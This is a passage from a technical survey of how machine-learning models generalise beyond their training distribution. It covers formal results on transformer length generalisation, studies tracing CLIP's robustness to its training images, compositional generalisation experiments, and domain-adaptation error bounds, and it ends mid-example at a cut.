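C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting, made proofs possible. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use it in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a count or a true-or-false value at every position $i$. A line can check which symbol is at $i$, count the positions up to $i$ where an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, compare them, or combine true-or-false values. The program's answer is the last line's value at the end of the string.

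Deciding whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s, a task called majority, takes three lines: count the 1s, count the 0s and compare. Checking that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep takes a little more. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) give a program for it in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, which amounts to

$$
\begin{aligned}
D(i) &= \#\{j \le i : s_j = \texttt{(}\} - \#\{j \le i : s_j = \texttt{)}\} \\
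V(i) &= \big[D(i) < 0 \ \text{ or } \ D(i) > 4\big] \\
E(i) &= \#\{j \le i : V(j)\} \\
A(i) &= \big[E(i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ D(i) = 0\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s_j$ is the symbol at position $j$, $D$ is the number of brackets still open, $V$ marks a violation, $E$ counts the violations so far, and $A$ is the answer. The program runs as follows on the string `())(`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
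|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| $D$, brackets open | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $E$, violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has equal numbers of both brackets, but the program rejects it because of the violation at position 3. The program has depth two because $E$ counts the positions where another count fails a test.

A transformer can carry out such a program by attending equally to all tokens up to $i$, which gives the shares of opening and closing brackets among them. Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the counts, and the same learned parameters work for ten tokens and for ten thousand. The difficulty on long sequences is precision, because one extra bracket among ten thousand tokens changes a share by only 0.0001, and the network must still react to it.

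### Why parity has no program

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it cannot determine whether the count is even for strings of every length, because it can only compare counts. Huang and colleagues prove this, beginning with strings that consist of $n$ copies of the letter a and programs that use no information about position. Each basic count is then either $n$ or zero, so every comparison of these counts has the form $\alpha n + \beta \ge 0$ and changes its result at most once as $n$ grows. Beyond some length, all these results stop changing. A count of the positions where such a comparison holds then either grows by one with every new symbol or stays the same, so comparisons between these counts also eventually stop changing. The same reasoning applies to each later step of the program, so its final answer is the same for every sufficiently long string, whereas the correct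 answer alternates between even and odd as $n$ grows.

Information about position solves this special case, because the number of a's is even exactly when the last position is even. It doesn't help when other letters come between the a's. Suppose a program can check whether a position is odd or even and can look back up to three places, and the a's are eight places apart with b's filling the gaps. If the first a is at an odd position, all of them are, and each has only b's within reach, so neither ability helps the program determine how many a's came before. The program again has only its counts to use, and its answer eventually stops changing as the sequence grows.

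A transformer can still get parity right on longer strings if it writes down its intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues trained models to list each 1 in the input and write the running answer after it. Each step then needs only the previous answer, and the text already written takes the place of a loop. Most models trained on strings of more than about 35 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings. But writing out steps reduced accuracy on longer inputs when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, because the steps had no short program while the original task did.

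### Positional encodings

Attention on its own ignores the order of the earlier tokens. Many transformers therefore add a learned vector $p_i$ to the token at position $i$, called an absolute positional encoding. If every training example starts at position 1, the vectors for positions beyond the longest example are never trained. To avoid this, Zhou, Huang and their colleagues shifted short training examples to random places in a longer window, which trained every vector without using any long examples.

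The theory of Huang and colleagues allows a program to use position in two ways. Periodic use depends on the remainder when the position is divided by a fixed number, and local use refers to the position a fixed distance back. Both work the same way at every length. The table shows which tasks have a program when these uses of position are allowed and which have one without them.

| Task | Counting only | With periodic and local positions |
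|---|---|---|
| Majority, balanced brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Is a string of a's of even length? | No | Yes |
| Are there three 0s in a row? | No | Yes |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | No | Yes |
| Parity | No | No |
| Is b the last letter, ignoring any e's at the end? | No | No |
| Copy any string | No | No |

A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, can easily do the second-to-last task. But the last relevant letter may be any distance back, so a local look-up may not reach it, and a count treats all earlier letters alike.

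Copying fails for a different reason. Huang and colleagues prove that when a program processes an input of $2N$ tokens, the information it uses from the first half to process the second fits into $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the program and not on the length. A random string of a million bits takes a million bits to describe, while $\log_2$ of a million is about 20. Whatever the value of $C$, a long enough string will exceed the limit. Adding two long numbers fails for the same reason.

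These results cover transformers with absolute position encodings or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to a larger language, C\*-RASP, with guarantees for the same two cases. Many other models use relative encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens. One of these, ALiBi, acts much like a local look-up, according to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026). Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, are harder to analyse and may make length generalisation worse.

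### A learner that is eventually right

A program shows only that suitable weights exist. To connect this with learning, Huang and colleagues define an idealised learner. For each $n$, it receives the correct output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among all transformers with room for $n$ tokens that reproduce these outputs exactly, it chooses one whose penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes, for every attention head, the sum

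$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_1^\top K^\top Q\, p_j \right|^2$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries. This term discourages attention between distant positions that never occur together in the short training inputs.

If the task has a C-RASP program with periodic and local positions, there is some length $N_0$ such that, when training inputs are longer than $N_0$, every transformer the learner chooses is correct on inputs twice as long as those in training. The proof relies on the penalty staying bounded, which leaves only finitely many algorithms the learner can choose. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

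For tasks outside this class, the penalty may have to grow without limit. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that a transformer can still represent such a task at any one length, but that longer inputs require more parameters or larger weights. A learner that prefers simple solutions will therefore tend to fail. The theorem implies failure on long enough test inputs, though it does not rule out success at exactly twice the training length. In experiments on lengths of up to 150, transformers mostly succeeded on tasks for which a program exists and failed on the others.

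The theorem doesn't give the value of $N_0$. It could be 50 tokens or 50 billion.

### Replacing a long input with a short one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) calculate a sufficient training length for some small models in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They take two transformers, $f$ for the true rule and $g$ for the learned one, whose outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input of up to $N$ tokens. They ask how large $N$ must be for the outputs to stay close on inputs of every length.

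The argument for one-layer models starts with how attention behaves on a long input. The theory multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length $n$, so a token whose score is $\gamma$ below the highest gets $n^{-\gamma}$ times the weight of the top token. If the computer rounds values of $2^{-p}$ or less to zero, this weight becomes zero once $n$ reaches $2^{p/\gamma}$. With $p = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, that happens at 65,536 tokens. Once all lower-scoring tokens have zero weight, attention takes a plain average over the tokens with the highest score.

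Apart from the last few tokens, the output now depends only on proportions, such as the share of the attended tokens that are 1s. A much shorter input can have nearly the same proportions. If 618,034 of a million attended tokens are 1s, a string of 100 with 62 ones changes the share by only 0.002. The proof constructs a short input $z$ that preserves the proportions for $f$ and $g$ at once, including those for tokens at each position in a periodic pattern. Then

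$$f(x) \approx f(z) \approx g(z) \approx g(x)$$

The middle step holds because $z$ is short enough for the two models to agree on it. The other two steps hold because $z$ gives each model nearly the same internal averages as $x$. Wittig and colleagues' argument for graphs has the same structure, with a nearby training graph in place of $z$.

The resulting training length is at most of the order of the larger of two terms:

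$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7\, |\Sigma|^6 \left(\frac{L\,\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $L$ reflects the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the positional pattern, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and $\tau$ is the distance of the local look-up. In the second term, halving the permitted error multiplies the length by 4, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The formula gives an upper limit that is far too loose to use as a forecast. For a language model with 50,000 different tokens, $|\Sigma|^6$ alone is about $10^{28}$. In small experiments, however, the error levelled off on longer inputs, at a lower value when the training strings were longer or the rule was simpler.

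Izzo and colleagues also prove a version for average error, which assumes that random sequences have the same mix of tokens at every length. Some such condition is necessary, because if long texts used words that never occur in short ones, no amount of training on short texts could guarantee low error on long ones.

With two layers, the first layer's result at each position depends on the last $\tau$ tokens and on the proportions up to that point, and the second layer averages these results. The short input must therefore preserve how often each combination of recent tokens and running proportions occurs, not just the proportions themselves. The proof builds a short input by keeping random runs of neighbouring tokens from $x$ and dropping the rest. This preserves the averages well enough in expectation, so at least one suitable short input exists. The required training length is much longer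 than with one layer and can grow exponentially with the first layer's weights. A length of about $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$, for some constant $c$, is enough to predict the next token from earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens.

### Lengths that no algorithm can compute

The simulation argument still holds when the averages change slightly, because the model's output changes only gradually with them. But a single bit can decide the majority in a string of a million and one bits, and a short string with almost the same proportions of 0s and 1s may have a different majority. C-RASP programs contain many such sharp comparisons.

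Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length, or even an upper bound on it, for C-RASP programs of depth two. Suppose we know that the true program has at most a certain size. A training length is sufficient if any two programs of that size that compute different functions disagree on at least one training string. Such a length exists because there are only finitely many programs of a given size.

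Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues translate each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. The hard part is multiplication. They represent $2 \times 3 = 6$ by a string like this, with capitals as extra symbols:

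`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

The spaces are only for readability. The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program has to check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's, but its counts run from the start of the string and can't be reset. The capital letters solve this by bringing the difference between the number of z's and Z's back to zero before each new block. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, the number of z's must equal the number of Z's. Additions and constants are easier to encode. The full program joins the pieces with separators and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

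This program and one that rejects everything differ on some string if and only if the equation has a solution. An algorithm that computed a sufficient training length could therefore decide whether the equation has a solution by testing both programs on every string up to that length. Since no algorithm can decide this for all equations, no algorithm can compute the length, which must grow faster than any computable function of program size.

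The result also applies to two-layer transformers that do not round inside attention. It is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which guarantees that a sufficient length exists but gives no way to calculate it. Simple programs such as majority can be told apart on short strings, so not every task needs enormous training strings. But a guarantee for all programs of a given size requires strings long enough to tell the hardest ones apart.

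### An exponential bound for fixed precision

Rounding inside attention invalidates the proof, because the multiplication program needs exact comparisons between counts of any size. On a long input, one token's share of the attention becomes too small to represent, so a fixed-precision transformer can count only up to some limit. It can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but not whether a string of any length has more a's than b's.

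Yang and colleagues prove that, for these transformers, training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough to ensure that the learned rule holds on longer strings, and that in the worst case they are necessary. For example, a program that accepts only strings of exactly 1,000,000 a's is short, because that number takes 20 binary digits to write, but on all shorter strings it gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything.

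| Model | Comparison of unlimited counts | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP of depth two, or two layers without rounding in attention | Exact | Exists, but no computable bound |
| Fixed precision, any number of layers | None | Exponential in size |
| One or two layers with gradual functions (Izzo and colleagues) | Approximate | Given by a formula |

Although real computers round numbers, the exponential bound does not settle the practical question, because fixed-precision theory leaves out majority, a task on which trained transformers do generalise to longer strings. Henry and colleagues suggest looking for an intermediate class of tasks, large enough to include tasks like majority and small enough to have a usable bound.

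### Fewer and longer training strings

All the learners so far receive every string up to some length, which is impossible in practice because there are more than 10^30 binary strings of length 100. Henry and colleagues therefore ask how many random strings a learner needs, as well as how long they should be. They study fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

One of their tasks is to report whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. The answer depends only on the set of letters seen so far, which can grow but never shrink. Henry and colleagues show that the disagreement between a true rule and a learned model has a similar structure. A machine that tracks this disagreement never returns to a state it has left. If the machine's longest path has at most $C$ steps, and the rule and the model agree on all strings of up to $C$ symbols, they agree at every length.

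A random string of $C$ symbols will rarely follow the whole path, however. With $s$ different symbols, the chance of moving on at each step may be as low as $1/s$. For $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{\text{constant} \times B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials with chance } 1/s\big)$$

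where $B$ grows with the size of the models. The table works this out for $s = 2$ and $C = 10$. The last two columns are relative to the number of strings needed when $a(K)$ is 1.

| Length $K$ | $a(K)$ | Strings needed | Total symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40 |

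Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings the theorem requires about 600-fold. In general, going from $C$ to $sC$ symbols reduces it by a factor of at least $s^C/2$, so a modest increase in length can replace an exponential increase in the number of strings. Increasing the length further brings little benefit. If the strings are shorter than $C$ symbols, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many there are, much as more small graphs could not make up for their size in Levin and colleagues' bound.

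Henry and colleagues checked the pattern with ordinary gradient training on three families of tasks, testing on strings five times as long as the training strings. As predicted, using longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed. More complex target rules required both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model mattered much less than the bounds suggest. The theory can't yet give actual numbers for a full-precision model, because the theory's constants depend on how many different values the computer can represent.

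### What the idealised learners leave out

Gradient descent differs from all of these learners. Huang and colleagues' learner finds a near-minimum of its penalty, however much computation the search takes. Yang and colleagues' learner can try every program up to a given size. One of the learners that Henry and colleagues analyse draws random weights until some fit all the training strings, which favours rules that many settings of the weights can express. Gradient descent does none of this, and it may stop at a rule that is only approximately right. Repeated runs on the same task can generalise to different lengths, and accuracy eventually falls as sequences get longer, even when the model has enough layers and precision to represent the correct program.

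The positive theorem also depends on a penalty that standard training lacks. Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights in a wide network have a similar effect, because they make attention between most pairs of distant positions weak from the start. Their argument makes it more plausible that the theorem describes real training, but it doesn't prove that the effect lasts until training ends.

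Yang and colleagues argue that if even a perfect learner needs very long strings, the task must be harder still for gradient descent on limited data. Their argument holds for a guarantee that covers every program of a given size. On a particular task, gradient descent may find the right rule from much shorter strings if it favours simple programs, as Zhou and colleagues suspect. It is unknown whether this happens reliably in transformers with many layers. The existing proofs about gradient training cover single-layer models or particular tasks, such as selecting a few relevant tokens from a sequence.

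## The view that broad data and larger models remove most shifts

The theorems about graphs and sequences apply only to tasks whose correct rule we can write down, and we can't write one for recognising a dog in a photograph. The third view doesn't require such a rule. It holds that a model fails mainly where its training data are thin, because there are too few examples there to rule out wrong answers. Adding drawings, night scenes and odd camera angles to the training set makes such inputs familiar, and a larger model can learn from all of them at once. This argument applies to covariate shift but not to concept shift.

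### CLIP's lead over earlier models

The best-known evidence for this view is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss that makes the vectors of an image and a caption similar if they match and dissimilar if they don't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the class whose caption is closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

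ImageNet-trained models typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on the replicated ImageNet test set, but CLIP lost 6. The difference was larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on the sketches. The trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14% on the sketches, even for a model that scores 68% on ImageNet. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the system closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted test sets.

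*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the hope behind the model, that enough varied training data would make everything "effectively in-distribution". It calls this hope naive and gives a counterexample. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test set, fewer than a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. OpenAI's researchers searched the training images and found almost none that looked like these digits. The failure is evidence against the hope that web data already cover everything, but it is consistent with the claim that models fail where training data are scarce.

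### Tracing the gain to the training images

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its success did not show that its training data were responsible. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, the amount by which its accuracy exceeded the trend line.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
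|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier experiments with random subsets of a training set | None |
| Captions in training | Same photographs, with captions or with class labels | None |
| Captions in use | More than 100 choices of wording | No more than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone | Little or none |
| Choice of images | Photographs from Flickr instead of ImageNet | Large |

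The caption test required photographs with both captions and class labels, so the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the text and another on the labels. Both models fell on the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the caption model with OpenAI's text network, which had been trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

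A second experiment instead removed nearly all the language. It used about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training was known to give high effective robustness. The model first learned from the images alone, by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same photograph, and then learned the classes from the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training. Captions mattered mainly because they made it easy to assemble a varied training set without paying anyone to label it.

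The third view therefore holds only in a narrower form. Adding images of the same kind or enlarging the network moves a model up the line, but only a different mix of images lifted models above it. *CLIMP* (2026) disputes that data matter so much more than design. It replaces CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks and reports an average accuracy of 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, 2 points above the best transformer it tested. That gain is small compared with CLIP's lead of roughly 30 points on sketches, and the transformer scored higher on two of the five sets.

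### Removing near-duplicates

CLIP's training data might have included the test images, or pictures much like them. ImageNet-Sketch is a shift for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common. OpenAI's researchers looked for near-duplicates in dozens of test sets and found that these seldom changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But this check could miss training images that closely resembled test images without being near-duplicates.

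Mayilvahanan and colleagues could test this because LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, can be used to train a model much like OpenAI's. They measured the similarity of two images by the angle between their CLIP vectors. A model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in the collection, and 35% of those whose closest training image was quite different.

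For each test sketch, they then found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so that LAION no longer had closer matches to the sketches than ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. The ImageNet trend predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so very similar images explained only a small part of the LAION model's lead.

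### Removing a whole style

The deletion left many drawings in place. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and horses. The model could still learn what sketches look like from the remaining sketches and what dogs look like from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and other graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, setting the acceptance threshold so that 98% of accepted images were classified correctly. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier deletions were renditions.

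The sorting produced a training set of 57 million natural photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on three sets of this size. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
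| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as one trained with them, but it was no less accurate on photographs. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the "natural" images were selected with 98% precision, so about a million of them could be something else. Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on random web images, whether each had 4 million training images or 57 million.

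The model trained only on photographs kept some of CLIP's robustness. It was as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on the full mixture, both on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints and on photographs chosen because they had misled an earlier model. Training on more photographs also helped a little with drawings, reducing the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

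Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalisation. A supporter of the third view can accept every number in the table and reply that broad data are supposed to work this way. The two sides differ over what CLIP's score on sketches means. The score is a fair guide to how well CLIP will do on other sketches, but it gives little evidence of how CLIP would do on a kind of picture that the web lacks.

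### Pictures designed to be new

*LAION-C* (2025), by Li, Klein and colleagues, is a test set meant to contain images unlike those common on the web. The older standard test, ImageNet-C, adds defects such as blur and noise to photographs, all of which are common on the web. *LAION-C* instead uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the photograph from small unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, *LAION-C* is about 70 from the web-scraped LAION dataset, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

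The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people on sorting the distorted images into 16 broad classes. The best model and the best person did about equally well on three distortions, and the best model was far ahead on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted images. This is good evidence that broad training also helps with images unlike those in the training set, a benefit that would be unexpected on a strict reading of the coverage argument.

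Coverage still made a large difference when Li and colleagues further trained a large CLIP model on images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
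| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The gains of 10 to 43 points show how much usable information the model had been missing. However, it may have learned tricks specific to these distortions, so the last column is an upper limit and not a fair target. An earlier test, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), found that the original CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts.

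Recent models do very well on the older shifted sets. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a family of image models from Meta, reports an average of 86.6% on ImageNet robustness tests without training on ImageNet's labels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that combine images and text, still warns that strong models may get much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. This may already be less true of documents, since a Perception Encoder model combined with a language model scored 94.6 out of 100 on questions about scanned documents. On the third view, this is expected, because each new kind of image stops being a shift once developers train on it.

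### Testing the view when the training data are secret

The view is hard to refute when outsiders can't inspect the training data, because a supporter can attribute every success to coverage and every failure to a gap in the data. To test the view, someone has to establish what the data cover without looking at the model's results.

This is possible with open data. If the view is right, accuracy on an input should rise with its similarity to the nearest training images, as it did for the sketches. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because common subjects may also be easier to recognise. Deleting one kind of image and retraining is a better test, since accuracy should then fall on that kind of image but not on others. The experiment with natural photographs gave this result.

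For a closed model, outsiders can use an open collection such as LAION as a stand-in for the training data and hope that the two are similar. They can also create inputs that the web is unlikely to contain, as benchmarks of novel tasks do for reasoning models. Such a test loses its value if developers train on it, and Li and colleagues ask them not to. Developers can search their own data, but a search for near-duplicates would have missed the millions of drawings that mattered for CLIP.

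Researchers can also train small models from scratch on artificial data, so that they know exactly what the training data lacks. However, large models may not behave in the same way.

### Parts and combinations

A training set can contain many apples and many melted things but no melted apples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulates which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and finds that most of the possible pairs are missing. A thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives make a million pairs, and adding a second adjective makes a billion triples. No collection will cover them all, so the third view holds only if models can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

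Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how many combinations of shape and colour a model must be trained on before it can draw the others. They trained diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, to draw simple objects on request. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 combinations. They trained the models on a quarter, half or three quarters of these, always including every shape and every colour, and then tested them on the rest.

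For a fixed total number of images, accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of combinations in training. Adding more images of each combination did not consistently improve accuracy. The next table comes from a larger set of experiments, each with four or eight shapes, eight or sixteen colours and about 15,000 training images.

| Colours seen with each shape, on average | New combinations drawn correctly |
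|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

This gives the third view some support. If six colours per shape were always enough, the number of combinations needed would grow with the number of shapes, not with the number of shapes times the number of colours. But sixteen colours are few, and some pairs of attributes were much harder. When asked for a given number of objects of a given shape, models trained on three quarters of the combinations drew the right shape only 10% of the time, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged.

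Models had even more trouble with values outside the training range. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels was reliable up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Training on eight times as many images did not extend this range, and neither did using a network with about 14 times as many parameters. Sethi and colleagues also tested eight existing text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

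Uselis and colleagues explain how a model could manage with few combinations. Suppose that its vector for an image is the sum of a vector for the colour and a vector for the shape. Then

$$u(\text{blue circle}) = u(\text{blue square}) + u(\text{red circle}) - u(\text{red square})$$

and a model that knows the three combinations on the right can work out the fourth. They prove that under this condition, and if the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. For a thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives, that is 2,000 pairs out of a million.

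The networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only after seeing more than about three quarters of all combinations, when few were left to infer. With three values per attribute and one combination per value, accuracy on new combinations was 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images. Two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, did better. Their vectors were partly additive, and with two combinations per value, the better model could identify some attributes with over 90% accuracy, but not others.

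So scale helps, but it isn't clear that more of it would remove the remaining failures. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the necessary built-in assumptions. Their own design, which has such assumptions, improved accuracy by 23%. If they are right, broad data will have to be combined with an approach closer to the second view, in which the network's design favours the correct rule.

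### An answer to the chemistry results

Pretraining on large collections of molecules barely helped models predict extreme properties. Defenders of this view can answer that the collections, though large, were not broad in the relevant sense because they contained little information about extreme property values. Consistent with this answer, adding some extreme molecules to the training set helped, and the newest universal force fields have low errors on unfamiliar compositions.

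The same reply can explain why universal models failed on new pairings of familiar chemical groups. Their training data may have included too few pairings, as when a diffusion model is trained on each shape in only two colours. This is a guess made after the fact, but chemists could test it by increasing the number of different pairings while keeping the number of training structures fixed.

Even if broad data would remove most shifts, it is harder to collect in chemistry than in image recognition. People put captioned pictures on the web for free, whereas each new training molecule requires a slow quantum-chemical calculation. Chemists looking for a material with a property more extreme than that of any known material also cannot collect examples in advance.

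## The view that nothing can be guaranteed without assumptions about the shift

Without examples of more extreme materials, chemists have to assume that some pattern in the known materials also holds for them. According to the fourth view, every forecast of deployment accuracy depends on an assumption of this kind, and the training data alone can't show whether it is true.

### An upper limit on deployment error

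Theorists have worked out some assumptions that are enough for a guarantee. A standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that answer 0 or 1. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

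Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ is the error of $h$ on new samples from the training distribution, and $\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h)$ is its error in deployment. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

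Suppose $h$ is wrong on 5% of inputs from the training distribution. The pair with the largest gap disagrees on 10% of training inputs and 40% of deployment inputs, so half the divergence is 0.30. The best joint classifier, $h^*$, is wrong on 1% of each, so $\lambda$ is 0.02. The limit is then

$$0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37$$

$h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of training inputs. In deployment, this rate can rise by at most 30 points, to 36%. $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is also wrong, so its true deployment error could be anywhere from 0 to 37% (36% + 1%).

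We can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but a guaranteed estimate needs a huge number of them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their ideas by training linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then applying them to reviews of clothing. Each classifier used 1,600 counts of words and word pairs. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind, the full theorem adds about 9.7 to the limit to allow for sampling error, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing this allowance to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each kind. A network with millions of parameters would usually need far more.

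Even without that allowance, the limit was uninformative for some products, because the approximate distance from books or DVDs to clothing was already above 0.5, the error of random guessing. The theory was more useful for deciding how to train. Training on more distant products gave higher error, and the balance between clothing reviews and other reviews calculated from the formula gave low error in practice. With values close to those of the review data, the best choice under the formula is to ignore all other products once about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews are available, however many other reviews there are.

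The term $\lambda$ is harder to estimate, because doing so requires labels from deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues could treat it as negligible for product reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product. They point out that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to measure $\lambda$ accurately would not need to transfer a classifier.

### Two streets that look the same

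In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no method with labels only from training can do without either of these terms. They considered three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that $\lambda$ is small, and that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning each input keeps its correct answer. The first two together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

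Suppose a model must predict which of the 1,000 houses on a street have a cellar. The training data cover the odd-numbered houses, none of which has a cellar. The deployment data cover the even-numbered houses and have no labels.

| House number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the training data | No | – | No | – | No | – |
| True answer, first street | No | No | No | No | No | No |
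| True answer, second street | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

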